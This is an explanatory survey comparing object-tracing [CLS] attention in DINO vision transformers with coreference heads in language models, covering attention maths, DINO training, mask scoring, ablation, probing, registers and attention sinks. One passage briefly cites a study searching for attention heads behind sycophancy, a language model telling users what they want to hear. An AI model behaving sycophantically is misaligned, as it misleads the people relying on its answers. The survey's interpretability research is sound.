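# Object-segmenting attention in self-supervised vision transformers and coreference heads in language models

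## How attention heads work, and what it would mean for two of them to do the same job

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of vectors and uses units called attention heads to pass information between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models and many image models now use it.

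Some attention heads behave in ways that people can describe in ordinary words. In DINO, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, the attention weights in certain heads trace the outline of the object in a picture. In BERT, a language model, one head often links a pronoun to the phrase it refers to. Both kinds of head seem to pick out a thing, which raises the question of whether they do the same job. To answer it, we need to explain what a head computes and define "job" more strictly than by how its attention weights look.

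### Tokens and the attention formula

The items in the sequence are called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch is 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into the vector that the network processes. A learned position vector is added to this vector to mark where the patch is in the image. At the start of training, the position vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

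Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put an extra token, [CLS], at the front of every text and used its final vector as a summary for classifying the whole text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did the same for images. [CLS] doesn't represent any word or patch, so it has to gather information about a particular input through attention. The quality of the summary depends on training, and Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is trained further on a task. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that although current vision transformers apply the same operations to [CLS] as to patches, the normalisation step before attention brings the similarity between the two close to zero.

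The base versions of BERT and the vision transformer both have 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took these settings from BERT. A head therefore has the same structure in both models, and if a head in one does a different job from a head in the other, the difference comes mostly from the input and the training.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries,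 keys and values stacked as rows of Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key.

The example below computes the attention row for "she" in the four tokens "Ada said she won", using an invented query and keys. Each key has four entries, so √d_k = 2, and the query for "she" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

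| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight, all tokens visible | Weight, later tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| said | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| she | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| won | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

With all tokens visible, the head's result for "she" is 0.64 times the value of "Ada", plus 0.09 times the value of "said", and so on down the column. A final matrix maps this sum back to full length, and the network adds the resulting vector to the existing vector for "she". The four weights are the attention map of "she" in this head. In an image, the attention map of [CLS] has one weight per patch, so one can draw it over the picture as a heat map.

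*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula contains two separate operations. The query and key matrices alone determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices alone determine what it copies. Two heads could therefore have identical attention maps and copy entirely different information.

### Which tokens a head can see

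In BERT and image encoders, every token can read from every other token, but in GPT-type models each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. GPT-type models set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero, as in the last column of the table.

The restriction follows from the training task. A GPT-type model learns by predicting the next token at every position, and seeing later tokens would reveal the answer. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and had the model recover the originals from the context on both sides. A BERT head can therefore link "Ada" forward to "she" or "she" back to "Ada", while a head in a GPT-type model can only make the backward link.

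### Mentions, antecedents and coreference

A mention is a phrase that refers to an entity. In "Ada said she won her race", the words "Ada", "she" and "her" are most naturally read as three mentions of one person, while "her race" is a mention of something else. Coreference is the relation between two mentions of the same entity. An antecedent is the earlier mention that a later one refers back to. Here "Ada" is the antecedent of "she", and the antecedent of "her" is either "she" or "Ada", depending on the convention. These relations depend on context as well as the words themselves. If the previous sentence was about Ada's sister, "she" may well refer to the sister.

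Coreference is easy to confuse with anaphora, in which one expression depends on an earlier one for its interpretation. In "Every runner said she won", the word "she" depends on "every runner", but there is no single person to whom both phrases refer. A news story can also use the name "Ada" for the same person in two paragraphs without either use depending on the other. Two decades ago, van Deemter and Kibble complained in *On Coreferring* that the annotation scheme of the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations of text-processing systems, conflated such relations, and they recommended annotating coreference proper separately. The same confusion can arise with attention heads. A head that links pronouns to antecedents is doing something close to anaphora, and a head that links a repeated name to its first use might only be matching spelling.

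### Grouping, selection, pointing and binding

Grouping divides tokens into sets so that each set belongs to one thing. Belonging to the same thing is an equivalence relation. If a ~ b means "patch a lies on the same object as patch b", then the relation is reflexive (a ~ a), symmetric (if a ~ b then b ~ a) and transitive (if a ~ b and b ~ c then a ~ c). Any relation with these three properties splits its domain into non-overlapping sets. Coreference between mentions also has all three. For example, if "Ada" corefers with "she", and "she" with "her", then "Ada" corefers with "her". This shared structure is the main reason to suspect that similar heads might handle both the patches of a dog and the mentions of Ada.

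A head that reads from a pronoun to its antecedent computes a weaker relation, pointing, which is a directed link from one token to another that supplies it with information. "She" can point to "Ada" without "Ada" pointing back. If "her" points to "she" and "she" points to "Ada", that does not by itself link "her" to "Ada". A further step must follow the chain and ignore the direction of the links to group the three mentions into a set. In a GPT-type model, the weights cannot express any equivalence relation except the trivial one in which each token is alone. An equivalence relation must be symmetric, but hiding later tokens makes every weight above the diagonal zero, so the table of weights is symmetric only if every weight below the diagonal is also zero.

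Image encoders do not have that restriction, but their attention weights do not automatically form an equivalence relation either. The softmax normalises each row separately, so the weight from patch a to patch b can be 0.3 while the weight from b to a is only 0.1, even if the two raw scores were equal. Similarity is also not transitive. Along the side of a car in evening light, each patch resembles the next, but the patch at the front may look nothing like the one at the back. Extracting objects from these weights therefore requires a threshold or a clustering step.

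Selection marks some tokens as important without grouping the ones that belong together. *Rethinking Query-Key Pairwise Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a variant of attention that only selects. It drops the queries, computes one salience score per token from its key, and applies the softmax to those scores, so an image of 196 patches gets 196 weights instead of 196 × 196. The [CLS] map of an ordinary head also has one weight per patch, because it comes from a single query.

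That shape limits what the map can represent. Imagine six patches in a row, the first two on one dog, the middle two on grass and the last two on another dog, with [CLS] weights of 0.24, 0.24, 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25. The map separates the dogs from the grass very well, but it doesn't show whether the four heavily weighted patches belong to one animal or two. A program could split them because grass lies between them, but that division would come from the program, not the map, and the method would fail if the dogs touched. Two heads might each give most of their weight to a different dog, but then the dogs could be told apart only by comparing the two maps. If the patches on each dog give weight mainly to patches on the same dog, the patches' own rows in the full table contain the division that the [CLS] row lacks.

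Vision researchers also dispute these terms. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) states its claim in the title, and the claim concerns how patches affect one another. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) describes human vision as separating an object's features from the background and grouping those features. It reports that in self-supervised transformers, the patches with the highest affinity to a given patch are likely to lie on the same object.

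Binding means recording which parts or attributes belong to which individual. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle, and the two differ only in which colour goes with which shape. Patches can be bound to objects in the same sense. In text, representing "Ada has the key and Ben has the map" requires binding attributes to people. Binding differs from grouping in that it leaves a record for later layers to use. A head's weights may group patches for one step of the computation even though its output vectors don't record which patches went together. A network may also hold such a record in its vectors without any single head's attention map showing it.

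### Five points of comparison

Two heads that differ on any of the following five points do different work in at least one respect:

1. Which relation do the weights express?
2. What makes a query match a key?
3. What does the head copy?
4. What changes when someone removes the head?
5. What did training reward?

Heads in the same vision transformer can capture different relations, with some grouping the patches of one object and others linking separate objects. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) examined DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and CLIP, whose image encoder learns from captioned pictures. It measured the share of attention from an object's patches that went to patches outside that object, excluding [CLS]. In the first of two stages, patches attended strongly within their own object. In the second, they attended to patches of another object, which the models needed in order to judge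 how the two objects relate.

Matching comes down to a single matrix. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, note that the query and key matrices only ever act together, so that the raw score between tokens i and j is

$$x_i^{\top} W_{qk}\, x_j,\qquad W_{qk}=W_q W_k^{\top}$$

If W_qk is symmetric, the score from i to j equals the score from j to i, as one would expect of a test for similarity. If it is not, a head can pair things that complement each other, such as a query meaning roughly "feminine pronoun in need of a referent" and a key meaning roughly "woman's name". Patches of one object often look alike. By decomposing W_qk, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that early layers of many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify, attend more to similar tokens.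 They also stress that attending to dissimilar tokens can be useful because it brings in context.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) uses the attention formula to show a limit of matching patches by similarity. When two patches are identical, as with white patches from two white sheep, only their positions can steer attention between them. In deeper layers, the vectors already contain what earlier heads have written, so a match there may depend on grouping done several layers before. The head whose attention map shows the grouping may therefore not be the head that produced it.

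Two heads can attend to the same token but copy different information from it. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer language model, 10 of 12 by one statistic, raise the probability of the token they read from. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. Such a head could read from "Ada" at the same point in the text as a head that tracks identity, but copy only that the name is feminine and singular. A [CLS] head copies a weighted average of patch values, which does not keep each patch's contribution separate.

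Researchers test what a head contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and then measuring how much worse the model performs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this work and defend ablation as stronger evidence than visualisation, with several cautions. Many heads can be removed with little loss because others do similar work, and some heads take over only once the usual one is missing, so a small effect does not prove that the removed head was doing nothing. A large effect can also mislead, because zeros may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and because ablating a head with several functions removes all of them together.

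Training, the last item on the list, may explain much of the rest. Saponati and colleagues prove that when a model learns to fill gaps using context from both sides, each pair of tokens changes W_qk in a nearly symmetric way, because each token serves as both context and target. In next-token training, a token is context only for the tokens after it, and the updates concentrate in a few large columns of W_qk, which makes the matrix directional. As predicted, encoders had more symmetric matrices than GPT-type decoders in pretrained models of text, images and audio. The same difference appeared in 12-layer models that the team trained from scratch, where symmetry and directionality both started at zero and diverged during training.

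A contrast between grouping heads in vision models and pointing heads in GPT-type models might therefore be due as much to the training task as to the difference between images and text. BERT can help separate these explanations because it reads text but trains in both directions. The theorem linking bidirectional training to symmetry covers only objectives that predict tokens from other tokens, whereas DINO learns by making its outputs for different views of an image agree. The measurements are also medians over whole layers, so any single head could behave differently.

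### Why a map or a probe does not establish a head's function

Vaswani and colleagues published the first well-known picture of a head that seems to handle reference. In layer 5 of their 6-layer encoder, two heads gave very sharp weights from the word "its" to what it refers to, and the caption calls them "apparently involved in anaphora resolution". Kadem and Zheng trace a debate that began in earnest in 2019, when researchers found that they could change attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. The debate produced a distinction between plausible explanations, which match what a person would expect, and faithful ones, which predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Sharp weights from "its" to the right noun make an explanation plausible but don't show that it is faithful, so the word "apparently" was well chosen.

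A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to what the head does. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) looked for heads behind sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One head in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other when the prompt described a sycophantic persona, but it had no causal effect on the behaviour. Its attention changed because of information that earlier layers had written. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads by their attention statistics, for example as "previous token" heads when the relevant score passed 0.20. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that heads tend to put excessive weight on particular tokens, above all the first one.

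Probing examines the vectors instead of the weights. A researcher records a network's internal activations and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether two patches belong to the same object or two words refer to the same person. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information. However, the network may not use it, and it may not come from the head under study, because later layers receive information from all the earlier ones.

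Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, say "Ada said that" and "Tom said that", replaces one activation in the second run with its counterpart from the first, and measures how far the output moves from "he" towards "she". A shift shows that the activation influences the choice of pronoun, but not whether it carried the person, the gender, or a general trace of the first sentence.

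Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put these kinds of evidence in order and checked whether the weaker ones imply the strongest. The study used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five families of short problems: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

- Necessity: does zeroing the head damage one family of problems more than the others?
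- Decodability: can a probe read the type of problem from the head's activation?
- Repair: after ablation, does restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt undo the damage?
- Transfer: does the activation, moved into a different prompt, bring its computation along?

In the last test, Quirke copied activations from one prompt into a matched prompt that required a different operation, for example from addition into subtraction, and checked whether the model's top-ranked answer changed. One control used prompts that required the same computation in different contexts, and another used prompts that shared an answer but required different computations. If a control changed the scores as much as the real transfer did, the copied activations had carried something broader than the operation.

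In Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock arithmetic problems by 1.875, while removing any other family lowered it by at most 0.486. For the leading head, restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. By the usual standards, this head takes part in processing time problems. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 with the same-computation control. Wrong candidates and answers in impossible formats also became more likely. The head had carried over much of the source prompt but nothing specific to addition, so these results don't show that it stores the instruction to add.

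The other cases Quirke reports in detail had the same result. One head in Llama fully repaired the damage caused by its own ablation on digit problems, but changed the relevant score by 0.001 when moved to another prompt. Every head or set of heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the transfer test can succeed at all, and support for that is patchy. A related method, which adds a known task vector to a prompt that doesn't specify the task, raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. In a toy transformer trained three times, one run formed a compact internal state that could override the prompt, and the method detected it. The other two runs formed no strong state. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model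 and problem family, and Quirke does not claim that the untested components lack a transferable state.

The study used no pronouns or images, so it is not evidence against any particular coreference or object head, but it does set a standard for calling a head a coreference head. The corresponding experiment would take the head's activation from a text in which "she" refers to Ada, insert it into a text in which "she" refers to Beth, and test whether the model now treats the pronoun as referring to Ada. The control would use an activation from a text about Ada in which "she" refers to someone else. If the control shifted the model's answer towards Ada just as far, the head would have carried only a name present in the source text, not the link between that name and the pronoun.

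## The [CLS] attention maps of DINO

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO, a form of distillation that trains image models without labels by having one network learn to reproduce the outputs of another. They reported that in the last layer of a vision transformer trained this way, the [CLS] attention maps follow the outlines of objects, although the network was never given outlines or category names.

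### How DINO trains a network

DINO uses two networks with the same architecture but different weights, a student and a teacher. One training step on one image runs as follows:

1. The program cuts random crops from the image and varies their colours and blur. Two crops are large, typically covering more than half the image, and several are small, covering less than half.
2. The student processes all the crops. The teacher processes only the two large ones.
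3. In each network, a few extra layers turn the final [CLS] vector into 65,536 scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The loss compares the teacher's probabilities for each large crop with the student's probabilities for every other crop of the same image.
5. The optimiser changes the student's weights to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's.

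The 65,536 outputs work like categories, except that nobody defines them and the network has to find a use for them. For a large crop x and a different crop x′, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$H(P_t(x),P_s(x'))=-\sum_{k} P_t(x)^{(k)}\log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

where P_t and P_s are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. Suppose there were only two outputs and the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gave the same probabilities would have a loss of 0.33, and one that gave 0.5 to each would have a loss of 0.69. With two large and six small crops, the program adds up 14 such comparisons per image.

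DINO computes its loss only from the [CLS] output, so training shapes the patch vectors only through their effect on that output.

The teacher receives no gradient. After each step, its weights become λ times their old values plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. The teacher initially moves 0.4% of the way towards the student per step. This slow average performed better than the student throughout training. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for the 1,000 photo categories in their dataset, ImageNet.

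The two networks could also match perfectly by producing the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centering subtracts a running average of the scores over recent images, which lowers any score that is high for every image. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. Two scores that differ by 0.1 give probabilities in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 at the student's temperature of 0.1, and about 12 to 1 at a teacher temperature of 0.04. Centering alone pushes the teacher towards equal probabilities for all outputs, while sharpening alone lets one output dominate. In the experiments, training collapsed if either was missing.

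### From an attention map to a mask

To compare an attention map with an object's outline, Caron and colleagues turned the map into a mask by keeping the patches that hold 60% of the attention weight. The invented example below does this for an image divided into a 3 × 3 grid of patches, with a dog covering the four at the bottom right. The program sorts the patches from highest to lowest weight and keeps them until the running total reaches 0.60.

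| Patch | [CLS] weight | Running total | On the dog | In the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Middle right | 0.22 | 0.52 | yes | yes |
| Bottom middle | 0.16 | 0.68 | yes | yes |
| Bottom right | 0.10 | 0.78 | yes | no |
| Middle left | 0.08 | 0.86 | no | no |
| The other four together | 0.14 | 1.00 | no | no |

The Jaccard similarity between the mask and the dog is the number of patches in both divided by the number in either, here 3/4, or 75 on a scale of 100. The score depends on the threshold. Keeping 80% of the weight would add the bottom right and middle left patches and raise the score to 4/5.

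On the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, which are everyday photographs with hand-drawn outlines, DINO's masks scored 45.9, compared with 27.3 for masks from a network trained on category labels and 22.0 for those from a network with random weights. All three were ViT-S/16 models, small vision transformers with 16-pixel patches and six heads per layer. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7, 23.7 and 21.8, respectively.

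The score for random weights is about what chance would give. A mask that covers a random 60% of the picture scores 21 on an object that fills a quarter of it, because the overlap is 15% of the picture and the union is 70%. The supervised network's last layer was thus barely better than chance, while DINO's was clearly better. But a score of 45.9 means that the overlap was typically less than half of the combined area, so the maps are looser than they look in the published pictures. Caron and colleagues point out that the maps are smooth and that training does not optimise them as masks. The paper's main text gives the share of weight kept as 60%, but an appendix lists the same scores for ViT-S/16 with 80%.

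The scores are for the best head of each model. Finding that head requires the true outlines, so 45.9 is the score of the best of six maps, and a user without outlines would not know which one to pick. The other heads in the layer may cover other things. In pictures from the model with 8-pixel patches, different heads gave most of their weight to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

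### Why training might favour objects

One explanation is that DINO trains on different crops of the same image. Suppose a small crop shows a dog's ear and some grass, and a large crop shows most of the dog, a lawn and a fence. The student has to predict the teacher's output for the large crop from the small one. The small crop doesn't show the fence, so the loss is lowest when the [CLS] output depends on things that many crops share. Photographers tend to place their subject near the centre and make it large, so parts of the dog will appear in more crops than any given piece of background. [CLS] collects its information through attention, so putting weight on the dog would reduce the loss.

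This is a plausible explanation and not a finding, and an experiment in the same paper counts against the role of small crops. Caron and colleagues trained DINO with only the two large crops and also tested three other self-supervised methods that match views of the same image:

| ViT-S/16 trained with | Jaccard score |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 22.0 |
| Category labels | 27.3 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 |
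| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

Small crops raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on DINO's features from 72.5% to 76.1% but improved the masks by only 0.8 points. BYOL, which used no small crops in the paper's main comparison, had the best masks.

A weaker version of the explanation is still consistent with this test, because two large crops also share the main object more reliably than the background. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) gives it some theoretical support. The paper studies contrastive learning, which brings the outputs for two views of one image together and pushes those for different images apart. Under the paper's assumptions about the data, the best way to align two views is for every patch to attend to the same feature, possibly regardless of the patch's position. DINO has no term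 that pushes different images apart, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

However, object-shaped maps also appear in models that are not trained to match two views of an image. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six models of the same larger size, ViT-B/16. One was a supervised model, and the others were DINO, MoCo-v3, CLIP, MAE and BEiT. MAE and BEiT learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The team applied the 60% threshold to the [CLS] maps at every layer and compared the best head's mask with outlines from PartImageNet, a dataset of objects and their parts. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT all produced masks comparable with DINO's. This is surprising for MAE and BEiT, because their training gives [CLS] no objective.

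The same measurements show that supervised models also separate objects from background, but in earlier layers. In all six models, the match between masks and objects levelled off at around layers 3 to 6 of 12. In the supervised model and CLIP, it then dropped about halfway through the network, where the heads began to attend to sparse, repeating patterns of patches with no apparent relation to the image. Before that drop, their masks were closer to those of the self-supervised models. The low score of 27.3 for supervised training therefore describes only the last layer.

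The six models share the same architecture, and all were trained on photographs in which the subject stands out. Walmer and colleagues averaged the last-layer [CLS] maps of DINO and MoCo over 5,000 ImageNet images and got blobs in the centre, which they attributed to the way people frame photographs. This suggests using a fixed blob in the middle of every image as a stricter baseline than random weights, to show how much of a score comes from framing alone.

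### Selection or grouping

A [CLS] map cannot show which patches belong together, so we need the patches' own attention maps to test whether the same heads group patches. If a head groups patches, a patch on one dog should attend to that dog and a patch on the lawn should attend to the lawn. If the head only selects patches, all patches should attend to the same places.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, made this comparison, mainly in MoCo-v3. In the later layers, patches from two different parts of an image had almost identical maps, and both maps showed the shape of the object. The team measured the effect with normalised mutual information. They treated the attending patch q as drawn at random and the attention weights as the probabilities of the patch k that it reads from, and computed

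$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I is how much knowing q reduces the uncertainty about k. Take an image with four patches, two on each of two dogs. If all four patches have the same attention map, knowing q does not reduce the uncertainty about k, and the measure is 0. If each patch divides its weight equally between the two patches of its own dog, H(q) and H(k) are both 2 bits. Knowing q removes one bit of the uncertainty about k, so the measure is 0.5. If each patch attends only to itself, the measure is 1. A value near 0 therefore rules out grouping, but a high value could also come from a head that attends only to nearby patches.

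In the later layers, MoCo scored much lower than SimMIM, a model trained to fill in masked patches. An appendix reports the same contrast for other methods, with DINO scoring low like MoCo. Park and colleagues call this a collapse into homogeneity. A head whose map hardly depends on the attending patch is selecting rather than grouping, though they do not use those terms.

Walmer and colleagues also averaged the attention maps of all patches in a head and found that the resulting masks were about as good as those from [CLS]. A head that only grouped patches could not produce this result. Suppose that each patch spread its weight evenly over the n patches of its own group, with the background counted as a group. Every patch would then receive a weight of 1/n from each of n patches, which adds up to 1 whatever the size of the group, so the averaged map would be flat. Since the averaged maps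 do contain objects, the best heads must give more weight to object patches even when the attending patch is outside the object.

Caron and colleagues drew last-layer attention maps for several reference points in each of a set of scenes from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The maps differed between points, and the paper concludes that the network can separate objects. The paper doesn't score these maps, but they are hard to reconcile with a head that always attends to the same places.

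The choice of images may explain part of the conflict. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object. For a patch on that object, attending to the main object and attending to the patch's own object give the same map, so only background patches can distinguish the two. Park and colleagues used ImageNet, while COCO scenes often contain several objects. Their measure also averages over heads. In the third layer of MoCo, they found a few heads with values close to 1 among many low ones, and the average could similarly hide a few grouping heads in DINO.

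Selection describes the [CLS] maps better than grouping does. The patches' maps may contain some grouping, as *Beyond the Doors of Perception* found for DINOv2, but the direct evidence for this in the original DINO is a handful of pictures. Even in later models, attention is an unreliable guide to which patches belong together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* compared attention weights with IsSameObject, a trained probe's readout of whether two patches are on the same object. The correlation was weak in early layers, and in later layers some attention went to background patches that scored low on IsSameObject.

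### Removing the heads

No published study appears to have removed the object-tracing heads from DINO and measured what the network loses, so their contribution to the output is less well documented than their attention maps.

The closest work, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026), removes heads to steer a model. It keeps the last-layer heads with the most attention inside a chosen region of the image and sets the outputs of the others to zero. It then scales up the remaining outputs to keep the total at a similar size, so if 4 of 16 heads are left, each output is multiplied by 4. During training, the student receives the whole image with only the heads for a given box switched on, and has to match the teacher's output for a crop of that box. A second loss trains the student, with heads chosen for the area around the box, to match the teacher's output for the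 image with the box masked out.

Nozawa and colleagues trained separate DINOv2 models from scratch, with and without these two losses. In the model without them, the last-layer heads had similar maps concentrated on the centre of the image, which casts some doubt on the idea that heads naturally divide the objects in a scene among themselves. In the model with both, the heads covered different areas, and the masks overlapped more with the true objects (67.3% against 63.7% on one dataset, 60.7% against 58.1% on another). This model was slightly worse at classification. The experiment shows that heads can learn to divide up an image, but it does not measure what any one head contributes in an ordinary model. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablates individual heads to find those that harm the image representation, but it does so in CLIP.

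Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, removed whole tokens instead of heads. When they set [CLS] to zero after every layer of a small DINOv2 model, the accuracy of segmentation from the patch vectors fell from 70.8% to 33.7%. This suggests that patches use some of the information [CLS] has collected. But zeroing a token can exaggerate the drop, and the same paper shows that it can be very misleading for register tokens.

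A direct test on DINO would be fairly simple because, in the last layer, each head's contribution to [CLS] reaches the output without passing through another attention layer. An experimenter could replace one head's output with its average over many images and check whether the [CLS] vector loses more information about the object that head attends to than about other objects in the scene.

### Stray patches and registers

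The clean maps of DINO turned out to be an exception. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the supervised model DeiT-III, a few patches in empty background, such as plain sky, draw very high attention. In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches made up 2.4% of all patches, and their output vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the others. They emerged around layer 15 of 40 and after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

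Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of these patches. The probes located an ordinary patch in the image 41.7% of the time and a stray patch only 22.8% of the time, and they also reconstructed the pixels of stray patches less well. But stray patches were better for classifying the whole image from a single patch. On a dataset of aircraft types, a random ordinary patch gave 17.1% accuracy and a stray patch 79.1%, compared with 87.3% for [CLS]. The team concluded that large networks learn to recognise patches that add little to their neighbours, discard their contents, and use the space to store and process information about the whole image.

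To provide that space separately, they added a few learnable tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end. A single register was enough to remove the stray patches from the maps. Registers also helped a method that finds objects from the similarity between patches. Its success rate with DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% of images, still below the 61.9% reached with the original DINO. Some registers attended mostly to different objects in the scene, although training did not require this.

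Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments on more models. They confirmed most of the results for the largest DINOv2 model but found that two of the claims do not generalise. Small models, including small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, can also have patches with unusually long vectors. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some patches with very high attention had output vectors of normal length, so the two symptoms do not always occur together.

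That second exception may depend on the layer measured, since Baxevanakis and colleagues measured only the last one. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found very long vectors from layer 17 onwards in a DINOv2 model of the same size, but the lengths dropped again in the last layer.

### Why trained registers are unnecessary

Jiang and colleagues traced the stray patches to a single layer. Each transformer layer has a second part after attention, in which units called neurons process every token separately. The long vectors appeared directly after this part of that layer, and high attention from [CLS] followed. Fewer than ten neurons in the layer were consistently very active on the stray patches in OpenCLIP, and fewer than 25 in DINOv2.

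The team then copied the highest activation of each neuron their search had found to a patch of their choice and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the attention moved to the chosen patch, so the team could arrange stray patches in the shape of a heart. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had no effect. They also appended an extra token filled with zeros to the input and moved the activations there. This "test-time register" cleaned up the model's maps without retraining. The success rate of the object-finding method rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

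Cleaner maps did not produce much better masks, though. When Jiang and colleagues made masks from DINOv2's averaged [CLS] maps, the test-time register raised their overlap with the true objects only from 38.3% to 38.9%. The model with trained registers scored lower, at 33.9%.

The network does need something in place of the stray patches. In OpenCLIP, silencing the responsible neurons without adding a register lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. But the replacement can be the same for every image. Jiang and colleagues gave each head one additional key k′ and one additional value v′, which they obtained by averaging a test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images:

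$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[\,K^{\top}\;\;k'\,]}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

With this fixed addition and no register, accuracy returned to 71.3%. Parodi and colleagues reached a similar result for trained registers by replacing their contents in small models and measuring classification accuracy on ImageNet:

| Contents of the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
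|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from another image | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The rows that replace the registers with something other than zeros show that any typical contents are enough, at least for a network whose weights stay fixed. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the registers hold vital information about each image. Probes can read information about the whole image from registers and stray patches, but the network can do without it in these tasks. This weakens the idea that registers and stray patches mainly serve as memory.

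### Attention sinks in language models

Some tokens in language models draw attention in a similar way. In GPT-type models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. In BERT, many put it on [SEP], a token that marks the end of a piece of text. Jiang and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with naming these tokens "attention sinks".

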